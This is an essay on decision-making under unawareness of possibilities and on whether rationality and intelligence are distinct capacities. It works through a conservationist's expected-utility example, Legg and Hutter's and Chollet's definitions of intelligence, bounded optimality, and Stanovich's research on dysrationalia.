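# Rationality, Intelligence and Planning for Possibilities Not Yet Conceived

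## Unknown unknowns and the terms of the question

An unknown unknown is a possibility that matters to a decision but that the decision-maker has not considered. A traveller who wonders whether the train will be late faces ordinary uncertainty and can give a delay at least a rough probability. If it has never occurred to the traveller that the line may have closed, they cannot give that possibility any probability. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied unknown unknowns under names that include "unawareness", "unforeseen contingencies" and "ignorance".

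People often conflate rationality and intelligence. Most decision theorists use "rationality" to mean how well someone chooses given what they want and believe. Intelligence is, roughly, how well someone solves problems and learns. Neither description obviously includes thinking of the right possibilities, and a choice can go badly wrong when someone fails to think of them.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

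In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) distinguished risk, which people can measure from general principles or past statistics, from uncertainty, which they cannot measure because the case is too unusual to group with others. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory, who has too few similar cases from which to estimate the odds that the expansion will be profitable.

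Both of these people can list what might happen. Under unawareness, the list is missing some possibilities. In CNN's transcript *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, distinguishes "known unknowns", the gaps people know they have, from "unknown unknowns", the ones "we don't know we don't know". The remark made the phrase famous, but engineers already knew it in the 1950s, as Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde point out in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. Zeckhauser, in *New Frontiers Beyond Risk and Uncertainty*, calls this predicament "ignorance" and considers it more important than risk. One of Zeckhauser's examples is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the United States hardly anticipated despite having thousands of experts.

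The step from uncertainty to unawareness is bigger than the step from risk to uncertainty. Decision theorists handled missing odds by letting people supply their own. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of the 1940s, the probabilities are given, as they are in a casino. In the later theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, each person brings their own degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. But these theories still take the list of possible states of the world as given, and nobody can assign a credence to a possibility they haven't thought of. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, sets out to address this limitation.

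It is easy to confuse this with assigning a probability of zero. Faulkner and his co-authors have a roulette example that keeps the two apart. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 and European wheels do not. Suppose that the wheel is American. A gambler who knows both kinds, and mistakes this wheel for a European one, has thought of 00 and ruled it out. A gambler who has only ever heard of European wheels has not thought of it at all. Both will be astonished by the same spin, but only the first had a belief that someone could have corrected by saying "look at the wheel again". (Strictly, Faulkner and colleagues would call the second gambler's 00 an unimagined value of a known unknown, since the gambler does know that the result of the spin is open. For the purposes of a decision this makes little difference: 00 is missing from the calculation, and "unknown unknown" is used here for any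 such omission.)

### The conservationist's decision

Most of what follows uses a small example from Steele and Stefánsson. A conservationist cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests, and an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, is spreading. She can release a moth or keep pulling the plants up by hand, but she doesn't know whether the moth will eat the cactus.

A decision table lists her options as rows and the possible states of the world as columns. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state.

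| | Moth would eat the cactus | Moth would not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| **Release the moth** | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thriving, resources wasted |
| **Carry on by hand** | Cactus thriving | Cactus thriving |

To choose, she needs two more ingredients. One is a credence for each state. The other is a utility for each outcome, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an option is then the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome the option has there:

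EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

This form of the formula applies when the probability of a state does not depend on which option she picks. That holds here, because releasing the moth does not affect whether it is the sort that would eat the cactus. Under standard theory, she should take the option with the highest total.

Steele and Stefánsson give her a credence of 0.9 that the moth would eat the cactus, and so 0.1 that it would not. They don't specify utilities, so the ones used here are made up: 100 for eradicating the cactus, 0 for a thriving cactus, and −20 for a thriving cactus with resources wasted. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20) = 88, while carrying on by hand has an expected utility of 0, so she releases the moth.

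It never occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her reasoning about the possibilities she did consider is sound. Her credences add up to one, as the rules of probability require, so she can't be led into a set of bets that loses money however things turn out (a Dutch book). She also picked the option that scores best by her own values.

Now suppose she includes the possibility of a new pest, gives it a probability of 0.3 whether or not the moth also eats the cactus, and values it at −400 on the same scale. The score for releasing the moth falls by 0.3 × 400 = 120, from 88 to −32, and carrying on by hand becomes the better choice. Any probability above 0.22 would reverse the choice. Her ends and the formula are the same in both calculations, and only the list of possibilities has changed.

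Not every omission does this kind of damage. For example, she may also have failed to consider a drought. In a later version of the example, Steele and Stefánsson suppose that drought is as likely as not, and that the moth would eat the cactus with probability 0.6 in a drought and 0.9 otherwise. Her overall credence should then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Considering drought improves her estimate, but with the made-up utilities above, releasing the moth still beats doing nothing new even if a drought is certain (it scores 52), if pests are ignored. Decision makers leave out countless facts of this sort without harm, and it would be absurd to demand that they list everything.

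A missing possibility does not always lead to the wrong choice. The example is based on a real episode in Australia in the 1920s, when people released a moth to control the prickly pear and it eradicated the plant. Other such introductions in Australia went badly. Steele and Stefánsson also describe Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. Hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who chose it did not know that burning coal affects the climate, which is one of the best reasons for it. So the result of a choice is weak evidence of whether someone considered what mattered or reasoned well.

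### What it takes to be aware of a possibility

"Awareness" has a technical meaning in this literature. Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility in a given decision situation if and only if she could factor it into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone may know a great deal about moths and still be unaware, in this sense, that a moth could affect her plans.

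The definition covers two degrees of unawareness. In the more dramatic one, the person lacks the concept. Early industrialists could not have considered that a greenhouse effect might warm the planet, because the idea was beyond the science of their day, and nobody could have reasoned about electrons before the late nineteenth century. In the more mundane one, the person has the concept but overlooks it. Someone comparing careers may think carefully about pay, hours and prestige but forget about health. The conservationist falls between these cases. She knows what moths and pests are but has never connected the two for this decision.

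Steele and Stefánsson admit that this is a liberal use of the term, and that others might call some of these cases plain mistakes. The breadth suits their purposes, since an overlooked possibility is as absent from the decision table as an inconceivable one. But it makes blame harder to assign, because the definition covers both forgetting about health, which looks like a lapse, and failing to foresee the electron, which does not.

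Options can be missing too, which would mean a missing row in the table instead of a missing column. A modern conservationist might consider a targeted chemical treatment or a different insect, either of which could have served the same ends at less risk to the ecosystem.

### Expansion and refinement

A person's awareness grows when they first consider a possibility. This can happen in two simple ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one. The tenant mostly wants to make ends meet, and has heard that the rent may go up. At first the tenant considers two states, one in which the flat is available at a higher rent and one in which it is available at the same or a lower rent.

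Then the tenant realises that the owner might sell, in which case the flat will not be available at any rent. This is expansion. The new possibility excludes both of the old ones, so the table needs another column. Later the tenant hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect the cost of a mortgage. This is refinement. Nothing new appears alongside the old possibilities, but each outcome of buying now splits in two. After both changes the table looks like this:

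| | Available at a higher rent | Available at the same or a lower rent | Not available, because sold (*expansion*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent** | Pays more | Pays the same or less | Suddenly homeless |
| **Buy** (*refinement*) | Owns a flat; interest higher, *or* the same or lower | Owns a flat; interest higher, *or* the same or lower | Owns a flat; interest higher, *or* the same or lower |

The two kinds of growth can affect credences differently. Suppose the tenant began with a credence of 0.5 in each of the two original states. Those add up to one, so a sale can get a positive credence only if at least one of them falls. Refinement can leave the old totals unchanged. The 0.5 for a higher rent might divide into 0.2 with higher interest and 0.3 without. Whether a new possibility should always leave the old credences unchanged in this way is disputed. Real cases can mix the two kinds of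 growth, and some also involve dropping a possibility the person used to take seriously.

Whether a discovery refines or expands a person's table can depend on what she was taking for granted. If the conservationist assumed nothing about pests when she considered "moth eats the cactus", discovering that the moth may become one refines her table. If she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless, the discovery expands her table, because a harmful moth falls outside the possibilities she had allowed for.

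### What did she lack?

When the conservationist errs, the cause may be a lack of instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality or general intelligence. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* defines the first two in the way usual in cognitive science. Instrumental rationality is taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs, and epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. General intelligence in psychology means the ability common to performance on many mental tests, while in AI theory it means the ability to achieve goals or learn skills across many environments. Both fields also have rival definitions of it.

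On a narrow reading of instrumental rationality, the conservationist was fully rational, because her action fitted her goals and beliefs. There is also a wider reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates what would make a person's attitudes and actions cohere from what the person actually has reason to do. Its example is someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, believing it to be gin. The plan is coherent, but on a theory that goes by the facts, the drinker has no reason to carry it out. The conservationist is in a similar position, except that the drinker has a false belief about the bottle, while she may have had no belief about pests at all.

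Judging rationality by all the facts seems too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the idealised agent of classical economics as having complete information about its options and perfect foresight of their consequences. Such an agent would never release the wrong moth, but no human being has ever met that standard. The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives a more usable one in Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), where he defines instrumental rationality as behaving so as to get what you most want "given the resources (physical and mental) available to you". By this definition, the conservationist was not irrational to overlook the possibility of a pest if she could not have thought of it. If ten minutes with a colleague would have brought it to mind, the verdict is much less clear, because those ten minutes were arguably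 among her resources.

Her epistemic rationality is similarly mixed. A credence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus may fit her evidence well, but if she had reports of earlier introductions that went wrong, she did not use all her evidence. As for intelligence, Faulkner and colleagues expect people with both strong cognitive abilities and a good understanding of the situation to miss fewer genuine possibilities. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the improvement comes from ability and how much from knowledge.

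A lot depends on whether she could have thought of it. *Grappling with Ignorance* (Roy and Zeckhauser, 2015) separates momentous surprises that no one could have contemplated from those that people could have contemplated with some mental effort, or would have if strong emotion and wishful thinking had not got in the way. Effort helps only with the second kind. Knight noted in 1921 that some occurrences are so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but a moth eating the wrong plant is surely not one of them.

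The question "what did she lack?" is part of the trouble because it implies a single failure, when she might have done better at three separate tasks.

One is conceiving the possibility. Before releasing the moth, she could have asked what else it might eat.

Another is allowing for possibilities she has not conceived. People can do this because they learn which situations tend to produce surprises, and releasing a foreign species is one of them. Zeckhauser calls this "recognized" ignorance, as opposed to the unrecognised kind, in which a person does not expect to be surprised. Even without thinking of pests, she could have tested the moth in a small area first or set money aside in case something went wrong. Some theorists would have her add a catch-all entry to the table for "something not listed here".

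The last is responding well once the possibility appears. In one version of Steele and Stefánsson's story, the conservationist sees a moth settle on a native plant and realises what it might do. She had not planned to learn anything like this, and has to rebuild her table before she can use it again. This is harder than learning about a possibility already in the table, such as the drought. If she learns that a drought is coming, she can simply adopt the credences she already held on that supposition.

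Someone can fail at one of these tasks and do well at the others. Imagine a conservationist who never considers that the moths she is releasing could become pests. She releases the first ones on a small island because new species have surprised people before, and she stops the release when she sees them on the native shrubs. She failed to conceive of the possibility, but her failure did very little harm.

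## Whether rationality and intelligence are two things in any agent

If we ask whether the conservationist fell short in rationality or in intelligence, we assume that these are two things. They seem to be in people, since nearly everyone knows somebody clever who makes foolish decisions. But that may be peculiar to human minds, and in an animal, a company or a machine, both words might refer to a single capacity.

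The computer engineer Wei Dai argues briefly for this view in *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The forum's wiki defines general intelligence as the "ability to efficiently achieve goals in a wide range of domains", and instrumental rationality as, roughly, the art of choosing and carrying out actions that lead to the outcomes one prefers. These seem to describe the same concept. Wei Dai attributes the existence of two research communities mainly to history. People who studied rationality began with ideal reasoners that had unlimited computing power, and later looked for theories that fit limited ones. AI researchers began with weak computers and modest goals in narrow domains, and became more ambitious. If the two groups' work converges, the distinction may disappear.

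Wei Dai grants that, when applied to humans, "rationality" means a set of learnable skills for overcoming biases, while "intelligence" means the mental ability that IQ tests measure. But the post is about concepts that apply to all agents, and the human case is only a clue to those.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains.
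2. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best achieve one's goals.
3. Having that ability comes to the same thing as choosing those actions.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the premise about intelligence into mathematics. Starting from definitions by psychologists, they arrived at one of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote it as a formula:

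Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.
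- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The technical name is Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
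- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

An example with only two environments shows how the weights work. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. For the same reason, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and acts at random a tenth of the time.

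The sum cannot count all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so it needs some weighting. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but no examiner would accept that answer.

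Not everyone is happy with this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights do so much of the work. If the two weights in the toy example changed places, the specialist would win easily. There is a practical problem too, which is that no program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score. (The highest-scoring agent, AIXI, is not computable either.)

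Legg and Hutter notice that psychologists' definitions of intelligence emphasize learning and adapting, and infer that an intelligent agent must cope with situations it could not have wholly anticipated. But they don't equate intelligence with success. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to one and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. After a few rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, so the sensible players do worse than someone who says no.

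Legg and Hutter say that "yes" is the most intelligent choice in that round, given what the player knows, though obviously not the most successful. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. Because the gun is an unknown unknown, saying yes is surely the rational choice too. So for this single choice, rationality and intelligence coincide even though the result is bad, which is a point in favour of the identity argument.

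### Intelligence as learning efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that performance does not show intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn much else. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its designers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data, and the intelligence it displays is mostly theirs.

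Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how far each task goes beyond what the system has already met, what knowledge the system started with, and how much experience it needed. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less initial knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

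This changes which agents count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so an enormous lookup table would get the same score as a fast learner if both took the same actions. Under Chollet's definition, the table would get almost no credit. Legg and Hutter's prose is closer to Chollet's view than their formula is. They write that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that blind trial and error may solve it eventually. They conclude that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows.

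Chollet tests his definition with the ARC benchmarks, sets of abstract puzzles that most people find easy and that memorisation does not solve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The definition could still hold even if the test has this flaw.

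If Chollet is right, the identity argument fails as it stands. Two doctors might make the same choices today, for the same reasons, although one learned the job in three years and the other in fifteen. They are equally good at choosing means to their ends, but one learns much more efficiently.

A defender can reply, as one commenter under Wei Dai's post does, that learning from evidence belongs to epistemic rationality. On this view, an agent with both epistemic and instrumental rationality gathers information about domains and achieves its goals within them, which is very close to the definition of general intelligence. This argument is better than the original, but beliefs can fit the evidence perfectly and still cover very little. No amount of extra care in estimating the odds that the moth would eat the cactus would have made the conservationist think of the native plants.

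### What instrumental rationality requires

The premise about rationality omits a qualification that philosophers usually insist on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely agree that a person violates some requirement if they intend an end, believe that they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and do not intend the means. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. This person would be irrational even if they could take a bus instead, because the fault lies in how their attitudes fit together.

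The drinker who mistook petrol for gin passes this test of coherence, which philosophers call structural rationality. Substantive rationality means responding properly to one's reasons, which seems more closely tied to success. In a well-known case that Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss, Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational for ignoring it, because she is unaware of it. Some philosophers conclude that rationality is only a matter of coherence. Others still tie rationality to reasons, but only to those that the person's evidence makes available. Neither view implies that Lois is irrational.

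The point about beliefs also applies to options. Expected utility theory says that an agent should take the best option but doesn't specify what the options are, and Schwarz (2020) finds all the existing accounts of them inadequate. One difficulty is that a description of an option should contain nothing the agent is unsure of, yet be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts. Many decision scientists treat everything a person could do as an option. *Options as mentalia* (2026) points out that someone deciding where to take their partner for dinner would then be choosing from every restaurant in town, including the ones they have never heard of. It proposes instead that options are mental representations, namely courses of behaviour that the agent has in mind and takes to be feasible. A diner who knows of four restaurants and picks the best of them has chosen rationally, even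 if a fifth they don't know about is better.

The premise should therefore say that instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best achieve one's goals, *given one's beliefs and options*. The premise about intelligence should not include this qualification, because an agent that fails to notice what is in front of it, or can only think of bad plans, is less able to achieve goals across domains. The two premises describe different things, so the third premise, which equates them, is false.

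A defender could drop the qualification, and there is some precedent for this. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) separates theories that define rationality as consistency with a standard, such as logic or probability theory, from theories that define it as how well one achieves particular goals. Theories of the second kind make rationality and intelligence nearly the same. On such a theory, though, knowing fewer restaurants makes people less rational, however sensibly they choose among the ones they know. Anyone may use "rationality" this way, but they will need another word for what Lois got right.

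### Thinking takes time

Wei Dai's suggestion that the two fields might meet depends on a theory of rationality for agents with limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes four notions of rationality, the last of which is meant to be such a theory.

Imagine a robot that has to carry a parcel to a hospital by a main road, a side road or a tunnel. Its maps and traffic data imply an expected value of 60 for the main road, 70 for the side road and 100 for the tunnel if it leaves at once. Each second of delay costs one point. The robot does not start out knowing these values, though, and has to work them out from the data. If it does no thinking, it takes the main road. A quick check takes 5 seconds and picks the side road, while a full calculation takes 50 seconds and picks the tunnel. (The numbers are made up.)

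**Perfect rationality** means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information acquired so far. A perfectly rational robot takes the tunnel immediately and gets 100. It doesn't need to be omniscient, because the expectation depends on its own beliefs. But it must reach the answer instantly, which no real machine can do outside trivial environments.

**Calculative rationality** means eventually returning what would have been the right choice when the deliberation began. This robot does the full calculation, takes the tunnel and gets 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than it would have got without deliberating. Russell and Subramanian note that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

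**Metalevel rationality** means finding the best combination of computation and action, where the computation must select the action. For the robot, the best combination is the quick check followed by the side road, which gives 70 − 5 = 65. But working out which computation is worth doing also takes time. If it takes 20 seconds, the robot ends up with 65 − 20 = 45.

**Bounded optimality** means behaving as well as possible given one's computational resources. The designer optimises the program, rather than each action or stretch of thinking, by comparing all the programs the robot's hardware could run and picking the one that does best over the junctions the robot will meet. Suppose the winner is "always do the quick check, then go". The robot gets 65 at this junction without deliberating about how to deliberate. At some other junction the rule will do worse than another program would, but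 no other program does better overall. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the idea is attractive because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one, or a small group of equally good ones, must exist.

Russell and Subramanian propose that AI can usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, while allowing that this claim may not stand the test of time. Bounded optimality is probably the best candidate for Wei Dai's meeting point, but it still isn't intelligence, because it is relative to the machine. A thermostat may be bounded-optimal, running the best program its tiny chip allows, and still have little intelligence. A large computer with a wasteful program may fall far short of the best program it could run, yet achieve goals in a thousand domains where the thermostat can do nothing.

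Suppose there is a fourth road, better than the other three, that isn't on the robot's map. A robot with any of the first three kinds of rationality calculates from the data it has, so the missing road plays no part in its choice. Under bounded optimality, a program's quality depends on how it performs in the environment, whatever the robot believes, so if unmapped roads are common and useful, the best program will spend some of its time exploring. But Russell describes the program as optimal for a class of environments that "you're intending to work in", so the designer has to say what those environments are like, and can leave possibilities out too.

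### Three awkward agents

A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly seems to have much more rationality than intelligence, which suggests that the two are different. Another commenter under Wei Dai's post calls such an agent perfectly rational but limited in intelligence, since it can take in only the state of the board. The commenter writes that "Intelligence = Rationality + Other Stuff", where the other stuff includes handling many kinds of input and having plenty of processing power. Wei Dai raises a related possibility, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, that there is no simple theory of how to achieve goals with limited computing power. General intelligence would then require many specialised modules, and rationality might be the module that corrects the others' systematic errors.

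Someone who thinks rationality and intelligence are the same thing could say that rationality, too, should cover many domains. I don't think this works for rationality as philosophers understand it, because an agent with one goal and few options can meet all its requirements.

A brilliant agent can also act against its own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts the commission. Suppose he is the most gifted scholar in his field. He intends to finish the review and believes he will do so only if he starts tonight, but he goes to the cinema instead. He is still as gifted as he was, but he is as irrational as the shopper who won't get on the bike.

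Whether he is less *intelligent* depends on the definition. The commenter with the equation thinks that if we made such people more rational and changed nothing else, we would also call them more intelligent. That follows if intelligence means achieving goals, but not if it means learning efficiently, because a reformed Procrastinate would pick up a new subject no faster than before.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives an odd result for agents that do badly on purpose. They say that, leaving such agents aside, the lowest scorer would be one that acts at random. An agent that always worked out which action paid best, and then took the worst, would score even lower. Yet it would need as much insight into its environment as the champion. (If it *wanted* low rewards, of course, it would be serving its own ends very well. The formula measures success at collecting the reward and ignores any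 other ends the agent may have.)

One commenter suggests that intelligence and rationality differ in humans because we have both a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, and that an AI without this division would have only "overall optimization power". This may be true of Procrastinate's kind of failure, but it does not explain the case of the noughts-and-crosses player, which has no internal conflict.

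It also doesn't help with an agent that chooses flawlessly from a poor list. After the conservationist adds the pest to her table, her best option is to carry on by hand, which scores 0. Suppose that releasing a different insect would score 60 by the same values, but she has not thought of it. A colleague with the same ends, evidence and decision rule thinks of it and scores 60. Each of them took the best option on her list, and their scores differ only because their lists do.

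### Selecting and generating

This case suggests dividing the two capacities so that rationality selects from a set of possibilities and intelligence also enlarges the set. Another commenter reaches a similar division from how the words are used. People, the commenter says, speak of rationality when somebody picks from a few listed choices, and of intelligence when there are very many potential choices. The commenter adds that hardly anyone calls it irrational not to invent something, but that being unable to invent something simple is certainly unintelligent.

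This describes usage only roughly. Many intelligence tests are multiple choice, as the same commenter admits, so they test selection too. The word "also" in the proposal covers this, since it means intelligence can help with selecting as well as generating.

A harder problem is that the distinction between selecting and generating possibilities can seem to depend on how finely we describe an agent's actions. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent picks each action from a fixed, finite set, such as left, right, up and down. By that standard, writing a novel is only selecting which key to press next, and inventing the steam engine is only selecting hand movements. If all actions are ultimately selections of this kind, generating possibilities consists only of choosing.

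But no finite agent deliberates at that level. There are so many possible sequences of keystrokes that a novelist can consider almost none of them. A few plans come to mind, and the novelist chooses among those. Whatever produces the plans can do so well or badly, regardless of how well the novelist then chooses. An agent that could examine every sequence of actions instantly and without using any resources would have no plans left to generate, so this difference between rationality and intelligence would vanish. No such agent exists, but Wei Dai's identity would come closest to holding for one.

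Intelligence doesn't account for everything on the list. *Options as mentalia* separates two reasons why a person from a disadvantaged background might never consider becoming a doctor. They may lack the information to imagine it, or they may imagine it easily but believe it is impossible for someone like them, so it never becomes an option. If the evidence doesn't support that belief, the failing is epistemic irrationality or something close to it. Knowledge also matters. The colleague who thought of the other insect may just have read about it last week, which would rightly earn her little credit for intelligence under Chollet's definition.

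### Choosing whether to look

An obvious objection is that people choose whether to look for more options, and that choice can be rational or irrational. If so, a poor list of options may result from a bad decision, and rationality covers generating options as well as selecting among them.

The objection is correct about the decision to look. Suppose the conservationist could spend a day asking around, which she counts as a loss of 5 on her scale, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance of finding an option worth 60 when her current best is worth 0. The expected gain is 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 7, so she should spend the day. If she believes this and goes ahead without looking, she has failed by her own standards, just as the shopper has. She can make this calculation without any idea of what the option would be. She might base the 0.2 on how often a day of asking around has worked in the past.

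But suppose that she and her colleague both spend the day looking, and only the colleague thinks of the insect. They made the same decision for the same reasons, so they can't differ in whether they chose rationally to look. Nor did one of them get a further choice wrong, because nobody can choose to think of a particular insect without already having it in mind. She can only choose to do things that make the thought more likely.

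The colleague may have chosen a better method of looking, but she chose that method from a list too, which might include reading reports of earlier introductions and asking farmers what they use. If she chose how to draw up that list, she chose from yet another one. At some stage, she must start from a list she did not choose.

Russell and Subramanian encounter a similar difficulty with thinking about what to think about, and avoid it by evaluating the program as a whole. Doing the same here restores some of the identity argument's force, because a designer can compare complete programs by their results without asking whether a good score comes from better ideas or from better choices among them. When the score is bad, the designer does have to ask which is at fault, because improving how a program ranks its options will not help if it overlooks good ones.

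## What rationality tests measure that intelligence tests do not

Psychologists can find out whether people can be intelligent without being rational, or the reverse, by giving the same people tests of both. If nearly everyone who does well on one kind of test also does well on the other, the distinction has little practical use for human beings, even if it is clear in theory. If many people do well on one and badly on the other, intelligence tests leave out something that matters for decisions.

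Keith Stanovich has long argued for the second view. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he explains "dysrationalia", a word he modelled on "dyslexia" to describe the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. His critics agree that clever people do foolish things, but they doubt that the explanation is a separate trait that IQ tests miss.

### Three minds

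Many psychologists sort thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, while Type 2 processes are slow and take effort. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* reduces the distinction to two features. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whether or not the person wants them to. For example, a fluent reader who glances at a word can't help reading it. Type 2 processing depends on "decoupling", the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's picture of the real one. Anyone who wonders what would happen if they released a moth has to imagine releasing it without coming to believe that they have.

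Stanovich splits Type 2 processing in two, so his model of the mind has three parts. *Rationality & the Reflective Mind #1* (2016), a blogger's notes on one of his books, lists them as the autonomous, algorithmic and reflective minds. The autonomous mind supplies quick answers. The algorithmic mind does the effortful work, such as holding an imagined case steady while working out what follows from it. The reflective mind determines whether that work starts.

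Stanovich locates intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, in the algorithmic mind, and thinking dispositions in the reflective mind. These dispositions are tendencies in how people use their ability, such as stopping to check a first answer or looking for evidence against their own opinion. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, quote the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who contrasts "what people are able to do and what they are inclined to do". An IQ test mostly measures ability, because the examiner tells people to do their best and every question obviously needs thought. When making real decisions, people usually have to notice for themselves that they need to think carefully.

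The best-known puzzle in this field shows how the parts work together. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people immediately think "10 cents", an answer that comes from the autonomous mind. Someone with a reflective disposition pauses to check it. The check is easy, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get this puzzle or similar ones wrong, and it is hard to believe that they can't do the arithmetic.

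Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that complicates the model. People with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be right in their first, intuitive answers, perhaps because they had practised this kind of reasoning until it became automatic. If so, some of the correct answers that researchers attribute to reflection may come from well-trained intuition.

### Misers and missing rules

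Stanovich gives two main causes of dysrationalia. One is that people are "cognitive misers", who use the least demanding method of thinking available even when it is less accurate. He illustrates this with a problem from the computer scientist Hector Levesque:

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

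More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", because they aren't told whether Anne is married. But the answer is "yes" whether or not she is. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

Psychologists call this fully disjunctive reasoning, which means working through every possibility before drawing a conclusion. Most people can do it if someone tells them they need to, or if "cannot be determined" is not among the answers. So people who get the problem wrong usually could easily have worked through the two cases but didn't.

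People with high IQs are slightly less likely than others to be cognitive misers. In Scientific American, Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding miserly thinking at 0.20 to 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. His statement in the same article that people with high IQs are no less likely to be cognitive misers than anyone else is therefore a little too strong.

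The other cause is a lack of "mindware", the cognitive scientist David Perkins's term for the learned rules, strategies and knowledge that good reasoning needs. Suppose, for example, that one person in 1,000 has a certain virus. A test always detects the virus, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely are they to have the virus?

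The correct answer is about 2%, but the most common answer is 95%. If 1,000 people were tested, one would have the virus and test positive. About 50 of the other 999 (5%) would also test positive, so only one of the 51 positive results would be correct. Someone who has never learned to take account of how common a condition is (its "base rate") may think about this problem for a long time and still get it wrong.

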